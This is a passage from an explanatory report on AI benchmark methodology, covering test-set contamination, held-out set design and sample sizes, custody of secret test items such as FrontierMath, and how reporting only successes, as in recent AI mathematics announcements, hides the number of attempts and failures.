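Testers can also compare performance on a suspect benchmark with performance on similar material. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two Claude models only the text of a reported software issue and asked which files needed changes. They argue that this information is too thin to work out the answer. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

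| | SWE-bench Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named every edited file, from issue text only | 65% | 12% | 17% |
| Named at least one edited file, from issue text only | 73% | 43% | 35% |
| Named at least one edited file, with a list of the project's files | 84% | 69% | 87% |

The gap in the first row is striking because all three sets come from popular Python projects. The gap is much smaller in the second row, which may mean that fixes in the other two sets involve more files and are harder to list completely. In the third row, SWE-bench Verified has no advantage over SWE-rebench. The model may also know the projects in SWE-bench Verified unusually well without having seen the particular fixes. The researchers reasonably conclude that the benchmark is likely in the training data, but the experiment cannot show how much the leak raised scores for fixing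 bugs.

The cleanest comparison uses newly written items that match the old ones. In the best-known early example, GSM1k (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K and compared models' accuracy on both sets. As with MaxxBench, a lower score on the new problems may reflect practice or a mismatch in difficulty as well as leaked items. The comparison can also miss a leak that raised the model's scores on both sets, which the CareQA result suggests can happen. Writing new items is expensive, and Hou and colleagues point out that the new items may also leak once they are published.

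### What developers disclose

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if developers searched their own training data for test items and published the results. In *Position*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 language models and found that developers reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Four of these had openly licensed training data, so anyone could measure the overlap. For the other five, the developers published overlap statistics and explained their method. The researchers obtained information about three more models by contacting developers.

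They argue that developers should publish overlap statistics, training data or both whenever they report results on a public test. It is more realistic to ask for statistics from companies that keep their data secret, but readers need to know the matching rule as well as the percentage. ERNIE's overlap figure for HumanEval+ drops from 98.8% to 6.1% when the answer also has to match.

Competition gives developers a reason not to look for leaked test items in their training data. Godey and colleagues considered removing such items but decided against it, partly because they would have to compare their models with others whose developers had not made an extensive effort to remove them. Cleaning the data would have put them at a disadvantage that readers of a leaderboard could not see. They published the data, so others can measure its overlap with the tests.

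## How should a held-out evaluation be designed?

Anyone designing a held-out test should start from the claim they want to make, because the claim determines what has to be new to the system. They then have to decide how many items to use, who holds them, how often anyone may score a system on them, and when to replace them. They should make these choices before the first scored run, since testers who make them after seeing results can easily favour one system without meaning to.

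### What has to be new

The airline's 200 held-out requests are new but similar to those already on file. Success on them is evidence that the agent will handle more requests of that kind, but not that it will still work after the booking site changes or handle tasks nobody prepared it for.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sorts agent benchmarks into four levels of generality, each of which needs a different kind of held-out set. The paper reviews 17 benchmarks and counts how many had a suitable set or planned to add one.

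| Level | What the airline might claim | What the test must hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | The agent handles requests like those on file | Items of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | It can still book flights when the site or the rules change | Items from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | It can do any customer service task | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
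| General-purpose | It can do any office work | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess a benchmark's level of generality, because its makers had not said how general an agent they wanted to test.

WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, shows how a benchmark without a holdout can mislead. In 2024, the top agent on its leaderboard, STeP, scored 35.8%, over 10 percentage points more than the next best. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the specific tasks in the test. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, the agent adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, which works only until Reddit changes its addresses. If each procedure works 99% of the time and a task needs 30 of them, the agent completes the task only 74% of the time. The design suited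 STeP's developers, who had set out to handle tasks known in advance, but the score would have misled a company looking for an agent to use on other websites.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark makers are responsible for preventing such shortcuts, because designing one test well is much easier than inspecting every agent that takes it.

If the airline also claims that the agent will work for new customers, no customer should appear in both the development and the test items. If it claims that the agent will work next quarter, the test items should be more recent than anything in the development data. But a lower score on these later items may only mean that those months were harder, for example because of a strike.

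### Items that share a source

Many developers split their items at random, which works when the items are independent but fails when several come from the same source. *How to judge a competition* (Pavão, 2023) gives the example of microscope images of cells, where each patient contributes many images. A random split puts images from the same patient in both the training set and the held-out set. A model can then do well by learning peculiarities of that patient's cells, and do much worse on the next patient. Splitting by patient avoids this because all of one person's images stay in the same set.

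Software tasks from the same project's code repository raise a similar problem because they share code, naming habits, and sometimes the same underlying bug. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so developers who tune an agent on some of its tasks and test it on the rest are partly measuring how well the agent knows Django. They would have to hold out whole repositories to claim that the agent is skilled with unfamiliar projects.

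Overlap between development and test items is easiest to overlook when the items come from templates. Suppose the airline's staff write 50 template requests and make 12 versions of each by changing names, dates and destinations. If they put a random 20% of the 600 items in the test, almost every test item will have near-copies among the development items. An agent that passes 95% of requests from templates its builders have seen, but only 70% of requests from new ones, will score about 95% on this test. If the airline instead holds out ten whole templates, the agent will score about 70%. According to *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), many small variations of one problem can form clusters in which a system specializes.

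Splitting by template also makes it clear that the 120 test items come from only ten templates. If the agent tends to pass or fail all 12 versions of a template together, the margin of error will be close to that of a ten-item test. The staff would do better to write 300 templates with two versions each.

The split between training and test data should reproduce the difference between the data the developers had and the data the system will be used on. Keeping sources, such as patients, separate is therefore wrong for some claims. If a hospital will use a model only on new images of patients whose earlier images were in the training data, a test on other patients would be too hard.

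Items may also contain accidental clues to their answers. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle, describe a competition on detecting artificial signals in radio telescope data. The organizers had processed the files in order of their correct answers and left the timestamps unchanged, so competitors could predict the answers from the timestamps alone. They had also stored the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the background, which left a tiny but usable difference. Designers can look for such clues by training a simple program on file sizes, dates and item order, then checking whether it predicts the answers better than guessing.

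### How many items a five-point difference takes

Suppose the airline's current agent has a true success rate of 80% and a new one has 85%. The airline wants a test that will usually detect this difference, which by convention means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 95% confidence level.

If each agent gets its own separate set of items, the number of items per agent is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²,

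where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and δ is the difference between them. The 1.96 comes from the confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here, the two products are 0.16 and 0.1275, and δ² is 0.0025, so n is about 900. The airline would need 1,800 items in total.

A paired test gives both agents the same items. Items that both agents pass or both fail say nothing about which is better, so the calculation depends on D, the share of items that exactly one agent passes:

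n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ².

| Items that exactly one agent passes | Items needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 460 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 29% (the agents' mistakes are unrelated) | 900 |

Even in the last row, pairing halves the total from 1,800 items to 900. Two versions of the same agent will usually agree on most items, so the upper rows are more realistic for that comparison. The airline can estimate D by running both agents on its development items before deciding how many test items to collect. Smaller differences take many more items to detect. With D at 15%, a two-point difference takes about 2,900.

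The formulas assume independent items, so a test needs more items if some share customers or templates. An 80% chance of detection means that the test will miss a real five-point improvement one time in five.

Pavão passes on a rule of thumb for estimating a single error rate, which is that the number of test items should be 100 divided by the error rate of the best system. If that system fails 20% of the time, the test needs 500 items, and if it fails 2% of the time, the test needs 5,000. In both cases, about 100 failures can be expected. Ranking many systems may require more items. When Pavão repeatedly redrew test sets of different sizes from an earlier competition's data, the rankings were unstable below 1,000 items, and on most datasets they settled at around 10,000.

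### Who may see and score the items

Pavão describes three levels of access that competitions commonly use. Developers can see the answers to the training items. They get scores on the validation items but not the answers, and they get neither for the test items until the competition is over. They can use the validation scores to choose between versions without reading the items.

The person who holds the test items should not help build the system or gain from a high score. A log of every access lets others check later who saw which items.

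Many commercial models run only on their makers' servers, so even a careful tester has to send the test items there. Providers often let customers turn off the storage of their requests, but Sculley and colleagues point out that the tester then has to trust the provider to keep its policy and everyone who handles the data to follow it without error. Their rule of thumb is to treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network.

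By this rule, the airline could use its test only once with any hosted model. That seems too strict if the risk is a single accidental copy in a log, since up to ten copies of the MATH test set barely raised the scores of small models. The rule makes more sense if a company might collect logged requests and deliberately train on them many times. Testers can limit the damage by sending only the questions and keeping the answers, marking rules and grading on their own machines.

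The number of scored submissions also needs a limit, because every score gives entrants feedback on the held-out data. The reusable holdout and the Ladder limit the information in each answer, but a simple cap on submissions is easier to run. Even with a cap per team, the more teams enter, the more likely it is that the winner was just lucky, which Pavão calls organizer overfitting. In a Kaggle competition on detecting wheat in photographs, the top three shared $15,000, and third place beat fourth by 0.0001. Pavão suggests limiting the final round to entrants who beat the organizers' own baseline, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky win.

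### Rules to fix before the first run

The written rules should specify the version of the system, its prompt and computing budget, the grader, the number of attempts per item and the comparison that will decide the result. They should also cover how to score runs that time out or end in an error. DeepSWE's published results count timeouts as failures but exclude errors caused by the model's provider or the testing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. Suppose an agent attempts 113 tasks four times each, passes 340 of the 452 attempts, and crashes for unclear reasons on another 20. Its score is 75.2% if the crashes count as failures and 78.7% if they are excluded. That difference could decide a close comparison, so testers should choose the rule before they know which agents crashed.

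The rules should also say when the test ends. Testers should retire a held-out set, or at least stop describing it as held out, when

- someone who can change the system has read the items or the failed attempts;
- the agreed number of scored submissions has run out;
- the items or grading rules have turned up online or in training data;
- the best systems pass nearly everything, so that the remaining failures are too few to separate them;
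- the items no longer resemble the work, for example because the airline has changed its refund rules.

A replacement set will rarely be exactly as hard as the old one, so testers can run at least one unchanged system on both to keep scores comparable. If the airline's current agent scores 80% on the old set and 76% on the new one, a later agent that scores 79% on the new set has probably improved by three points. A reader who saw only the published 80% and 79% would think it had got one point worse.

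### Working arrangements and their weaknesses

Some tests keep all their scored items secret. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, publishes a leaderboard and some sample items but none of the items in use. Secrecy makes it hard to train on the items, but it also prevents native speakers from challenging them. Burkert and colleagues concede that some grammatical judgments in Quechua and Guarani may be open to dispute because the dialects vary so much, and outsiders can't check how many disputable sentences the test contains.

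ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, has several sets of puzzles with different levels of exposure. Anyone may practise on the public set. ARC Prize scores commercial models on a semi-private set, which becomes a little less secret with each company tested because that company's servers receive the puzzles. It reserves a fully private set for competition entries that run offline. Having both public and hidden items can also help to detect leaks. FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers stick to a given document, publishes half of its items and hides the rest. A model that does much better on the public half may have trained on it.

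Newly written or recently dated items avoid much of the problem of old leaks. DeepSWE uses only newly written tasks and keeps their solutions out of the relevant projects' public code by never submitting them. It also runs agents without internet access. LiveBench, a rolling benchmark, regularly draws new questions from sources such as recent news and research papers, and delays releasing the latest ones. However, scores fell on MaxxBench's altered DeepSWE tasks, which suggests that new items don't stay new. Rolling tests are expensive to maintain, many fields lack a steady supply of fresh material, and a change in difficulty between editions can look like a change in the models.

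A one-off competition can use answers that nobody knows yet. In the CAFA 5 competition, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet determined. The organizers waited several months and then graded the predictions against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months and tested them on software issues that had appeared in the meantime. Leaked answers are nearly impossible under these conditions. But the results only compare models that existed at the time, because a model built a year later can't take the same test on equal terms. Kaggle can run entries on its own isolated machines, but this excludes companies that won't hand over their models.

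Sculley and colleagues accept the loss of reproducibility because they prefer results that people can trust, and they want the field to repeat the procedure with new items instead of reusing the old ones. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they worked for a company that hosts competitions and belongs to Google, which develops AI models. Their argument is still sound for comparing the models available at one time. It is less helpful for measuring progress over five years, because that requires some items, or at least some systems, to stay the same.

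Canary strings take much less work. A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a test put in its files. The language benchmark BIG-bench has one. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, its training data probably included the files or a page that quoted it. The method relies on developers to filter their data, and it fails when someone copies the questions without the code.

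*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing test items in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it computes many intermediate numbers, and it can begin writing the answer from these numbers alone. Ordinary training requires the words themselves, so test makers could publish the numbers and keep the words secret. Because each model has its own internal numbers, testers would compute them with one reference model and translate them for the others.

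The proposal builds on experiments with related techniques, and several parts could fail. Attackers have reconstructed text from such numbers, although Al-Lawati and colleagues report that this is much harder with newer model designs. Errors in translation could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. For a small model, the numbers for 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes after heavy compression. The method also suits single questions better than agents, whose actions change what they see next, so it would be of little use for testing the airline's agent. Readers could not check most of the items, because the makers would release only a sample in plain words.

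### The case against secrecy

Outsiders who can't read a test have to take its custodian's word that the items are correct, that they represent the subject in the test's title, and that every developer had the same access. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that testing through a third party limits how often people can test and puts open-source developers with little money at a disadvantage. The custodian may also depend on funding from the companies whose models it tests, since hard items are expensive to write and AI developers have the money and a reason to pay.

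FrontierMath became the best-known example of this problem. It is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. In a revised version of its paper that appeared the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support.

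In January 2025, a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict instructions not to email the problems or use online editors. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work.

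Epoch set out its terms with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout of 50, for which it would get only the problem statements. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch acknowledged that its communication with contributors should have been more systematic and transparent.

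Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said in reply to the LessWrong post that the organization should have negotiated harder for openness, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing, though one of the contributing mathematicians doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others objected that a promise not to train still allowed OpenAI to score many experimental models on the problems and develop whichever did best. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

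The commenters' concern about repeated scoring matters even if OpenAI kept its promise, because adaptive overfitting requires only scores. Exclusive access would also give one company a development tool that its competitors lacked. None of this shows that OpenAI's 25% score was inflated. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

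The holdout was supposed to settle such questions, but it was not ready. Besiroglu had written as if it already existed, while Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. Fifty problems are also too few to reveal moderate score inflation. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets of problems, its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 would differ by 7 points or more about three times in ten. A company that has the problem statements can also practise on similar problems or try to work out the answers, which gets easier as its models improve.

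Epoch has since become more open about its terms. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. After corrections in June 2026, the benchmark has 338 problems, 12 of them public. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a newer collection of unsolved research problems. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions to these problems, but promises to offer it on uniform terms and never exclusively.

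This disclosure takes little effort and lets readers judge a conflict of interest for themselves. Custodians can also let independent experts inspect a random sample of the items and publish whole sets after retiring them. Before testing starts, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. When they release the items, anyone can use the hash to confirm that these are the ones they used.

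### A plan for 600 customer service cases

Suppose the airline has 600 past cases from January to September and wants to compare its current agent with a new one. It intends to claim that the agent will serve new customers in the coming months, so the final test needs both later dates and different customers. After replacing names and booking numbers with invented ones, the airline divides the cases as follows:

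1. All 240 cases from 1 July onwards go into the sealed set.
2. The airline looks for customers in the sealed set who also made contact before July. They account for 40 earlier cases, which it leaves out altogether, because using them for development would put the same customers on both sides.
3. It divides the customers behind the remaining 320 cases at random into two groups. One group's 200 cases become the development set, and the other's 120 become the validation set.

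| | Development (200) | Validation (120) | Sealed (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read the cases | Everyone | The test team | One custodian outside the engineering team |
| Who may request a score | Everyone | The engineers | The manager who decides on the launch |
| How often | No limit | 20 times | Once for each of the two agents |
| What the engineers receive | Everything | The pass rate, rounded to a whole percentage | Nothing until the decision, then everything |
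| What happens afterwards | The set stays in use | The cases join the development set | The cases join the development set |

The custodian logs every access to the sealed file and publishes its hash within the company. For the final test, the custodian sends the requests to the supplier's servers under a contract that forbids the supplier from storing them, and grades the responses on the airline's own machines.

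The airline should not report the best validation score as its result. If 20 equally good versions have a true success rate of 80% and make independent mistakes, the highest-scoring one will score about 7 points too high on 120 cases. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.75, it will still score about 3.5 points too high. If the chosen agent then does worse on the sealed set, part of the drop is probably due to luck in its validation score, but part may come from changes since July. The airline can't separate these causes using the two scores alone.

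The sealed set of 240 cases is too small to reliably detect a five-point difference between the agents. If one agent passes and the other fails on 15% of the cases, the set gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. The airline has to decide before the test how it will handle an inconclusive result. For example, it could keep the current agent unless the new one is significantly better.

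It could also wait another quarter. If it collects 240 more suitable cases in that time, it will have 480, slightly more than the 460 it needs to detect a five-point difference. But it has to decide to wait before anyone sees a sealed score, and leave both agents unchanged in the meantime. If the manager looks at the first 240 results and asks for more cases only when the new agent has fallen short, the new agent gets a second chance to win by luck.

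## What is lost when only successes are reported?

A supplier could sidestep a sealed test by showing the airline 20 difficult customer cases that its agent handled perfectly. Even if the airline checks each case and finds nothing wrong, it can't tell whether the agent solved 20 cases out of 25 or 20 out of 1,000. Without the denominator, the total number of cases the agent tried, the airline knows that the agent can solve such cases, but not how likely it is to solve the next one.

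Developers can leave out failures in three places:

- Items: the agent tried 1,000 cases, and the report covers only the 20 it solved. It then seems able to handle a larger share of cases than it can.
- Attempts: the agent solved a case on its fortieth try, and the report leaves out the other 39. It then seems more reliable and cheaper than it is.
- Variants: the developers built 30 versions of the agent and report only the one that scored highest. Part of the winning score is then luck, as with the airline's 100 prompts.

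A report can be open about one of these and silent about the others.

### How a 2% chance becomes 87%

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so pass@100 is 87%. A developer who makes 100 attempts at each problem and publishes only the correct answers will seem to have a system that solves nearly every problem, even though about 98% of its attempts fail.

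Testers who have made n attempts at an item, c of them successful, can estimate pass@k for any k up to n without assuming a value for p:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. If one attempt in three succeeded, two of the three possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 67%.

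In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 mathematics problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems across both runs, so its pass@2 was 17%. Both figures are correct, but anyone who compares the 17% with another model's single-run score is comparing two attempts with one.

Putting an average pass rate into the first formula is also risky. Suppose a system passes 2% of its attempts across 100 problems. If it has a 2% chance on every problem, it will solve about 87 of them given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves two problems and can never solve the other 98, it will still solve only two. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of the attempts at each problem.

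A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. A computer can check a formal proof, so a mathematician may not mind 99 failures if the budget covers them. The airline's customer gets one answer and can't check it, so the airline needs to know the 2%.

### What five solved problems cost

Mathematics is a good field for studying what happens when successes are reported without the number of attempts, because AI companies have announced many solutions and outsiders can often check them. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains of severe reporting bias in this evidence because "successes are announced and failures are not." He adds that developers often do not disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing power they used or how much people helped.

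Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". To get a full count, they fixed a list of 68 conjectures in advance and reported the result for every one. Bloom runs a website that catalogues questions the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, and he picked the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

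Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved Problem 1 in this run, but the attempt cost $405 at the model's actual prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model resolved five conjectures:

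| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| Problem 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| Problem 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| Problem 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

A report that listed only the cheapest successes could truthfully say that Astra had settled five open problems for less than $1,600. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem settled. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, roughly 2% of the total. The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per problem settled.

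The record of attempts also shows that the model's chances of success varied widely between problems. Astra solved two conjectures every time it tried, and more attempts would probably reveal little more about them. It solved each of two others in only one of three tries, so a single run could easily have missed both.

The failures are harder to interpret. If Astra had a one-in-five chance of solving a conjecture, three attempts would all fail about half the time, so a few failures do not prove that a problem is beyond the model. Some failed attempts may have contained a correct argument that the model could not express in Lean within its budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős result took 1.2 million lines of code to formalize, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

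The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. The page lists official benchmark runs, Epoch's other attempts and outside solutions separately, so the later solutions do not raise Astra's score. Many of these later solutions came from a large release by OpenAI that month, for which the number of problems attempted is much less clear.

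### Denominators in company announcements

A 2026 Google DeepMind case study also started from Bloom's website. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, an AI system screened 700 conjectures that the site listed as open, and human experts then evaluated what was left. The project settled the status of 13, but eight of the solutions were already in the literature, which left five that seemed new. Readers could not have calculated that success rate, 0.7%, if only the five proofs had been reported.

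Even when a report states the number of attempts, the number of successes can need explaining. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection. The agent resolved nine statements, but these belonged to only seven problems, because the collection split some problems into parts and included weaker versions. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously resolved.

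First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, sets ten research problems whose solutions its contributors have never posted online, so the total number of problems is known. Scientific American reported that when the organizers tried the first ten on AI systems, the systems produced confident proofs for every problem, but only two were correct. OpenAI then published its attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company said that at least five were probably correct and that one it had been confident about was wrong. If OpenAI had published only those five, readers would not have learned that the model could be confidently mistaken.

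In a second batch, expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Tao notes that four AI systems took part and that a success by any one of them counted. Each system may therefore have solved fewer than seven.

OpenAI disclosed less in its later releases. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents what the company calls a selection of its results. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. At $2,000 per problem, each of the ten results would have cost $4,000 if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, and $200,000 if it had tried 1,000.

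On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not release data on which problems the model failed to solve.

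The model's success rate on such problems may differ from the 9% obtained by dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems. The rate could be higher because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the model may have solved other problems too. It could be lower because some of the proofs may be wrong. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and it also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A family can also include consequences of the main result and alternative proofs, so the number of families may not equal the number of problems solved.

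The published figure for computing power has a similar gap. OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each of the 4,000 problems took that much, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family. Failures may well take more than successes. In the fixed-budget run on the Erdős conjectures, all of Astra's unsuccessful attempts used up the $300 budget. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the computing power used on each problem. Its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended disclosing prompts and computing costs, but OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the figures for individual problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

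Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). With that list, mathematicians could see which subjects the model is weak in, and testers could try later models on the same problems.

The list would also help show where the 4,000 problems came from. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them itself, because the questions were so specific or ran against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the suspicion is correct, even an exact success rate would be a poor guide to how the model performs on questions that mathematicians choose to work on. Bloom's list has a milder version of this problem. He chose the conjectures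 for their interest and difficulty, so the 3% applies only to problems of that kind. As its title indicates, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead evaluates language models on randomly sampled conjectures. With a random sample, testers can generalize the result to the whole collection they drew from.

### Variants that nobody sees

Developers can also report every item of a full test without disclosing that they tested many versions of the system and published results for only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies could test unreleased models there privately and then choose which scores to publish. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their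 errors are independent, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high.

The site's operator replied that any company could submit models, that it was not unfair to one company if another chose to submit more, and that it made no sense to show scores for models the public could not use. The charge of favouritism fails, at least if every company knows it can submit models, but scores will still be inflated, most of all for the companies that test the most variants. The operator could correct a winning variant's score by collecting new votes after it is chosen, and could publish the number of variants without revealing anything else about them.

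Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list 44 practices that can inflate reported results but fall short of outright fraud. Several of them remove part of a denominator:

| Practice | What the developer does | What readers do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Subset hacking | Narrows a benchmark to items on which the system wins | Failed items |
| Fishing | Tries many prompts and reports only the best answer | Failed attempts |
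| Golden seed | Trains with many random starting values and keeps the best result | Failed variants |
| Runtime hacking | Picks the model's settings after seeing the scores | Failed variants |
| File drawer | Leaves negative results unpublished | Whole studies |

For the golden seed, they cite a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet from choosing the best of 10,000 random starting values.

Leaving failures unpublished can mislead readers even if every published paper is flawless. Suppose 20 teams each test a training method that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one team gets one is 64%. If only that team publishes, readers will see good evidence for a useless method, even if the team reports its result accurately.

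Leech and colleagues do not estimate how common these practices are. They also doubt that full disclosure would be enough, since readers cannot sensibly analyse everything that a modern training process produces. That is a fair point about complete logs, but a developer needs only one sentence to report how many items, attempts and variants there were.

### What one success can prove

The best defence of publishing only successes is that successes alone are enough to support some claims. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that AI solutions to open problems "function as an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. A correct proof that settles a decades-old question is correct no matter how many other attempts failed, and other mathematicians can use the theorem without knowing how often the model failed.

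This defence requires the success to be real. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom objected that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists the ten as published solutions that the model located. They are evidence that GPT-5 can usefully search the literature, but not that it can solve open problems.

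Others also have to be able to check a reported success. In late October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Until outsiders can examine the proof, the announcement does not establish for them that the model can produce such a result.

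If the grader can make mistakes, a reader can't judge even one reported success without knowing how many problems the system attempted. Suppose a system attempts 4,000 problems and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers. If the system solves 2,000 problems, the grader will also accept about 20 wrong answers, so about 1% of the reported successes will be false. If the system solves only 40, the grader will accept about 40 wrong answers, and half of the reported successes will be false. Any one reported success is therefore far less trustworthy in the second case. Lean largely removes this difficulty for mathematics, provided the formal statement matches the original question, but most other fields have no such checker.

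Whether a claim needs a denominator therefore depends on what it says, as a few claims about the airline's agent illustrate:

| Claim | Denominator needed? | What the supplier should report |
|---|---|---|
| It can rebook a journey across three airlines | No, if the success is easy to verify | One checked case, and any human help |
| It handles most rebooking requests | Yes | Every request tried, and the attempts at each |
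| It resolves a request for 50 cents | Yes | Total spending, including failed attempts |
| It is better than a rival agent | Yes, for both agents | The same items and number of attempts for both, and how many variants of each the supplier tried |
| It never reveals another customer's booking | Yes, to support the claim; no, to refute it | The number of attempts to make it do so, and every success |

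For the last claim, the tester succeeds when the agent fails. One verified leak disproves the claim, however many attempts came before. But if the tester reports no leaks, readers need to know the number of attempts. After 300 independent attempts without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, compared with 63% after only three.

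## What does a pass rate leave out?

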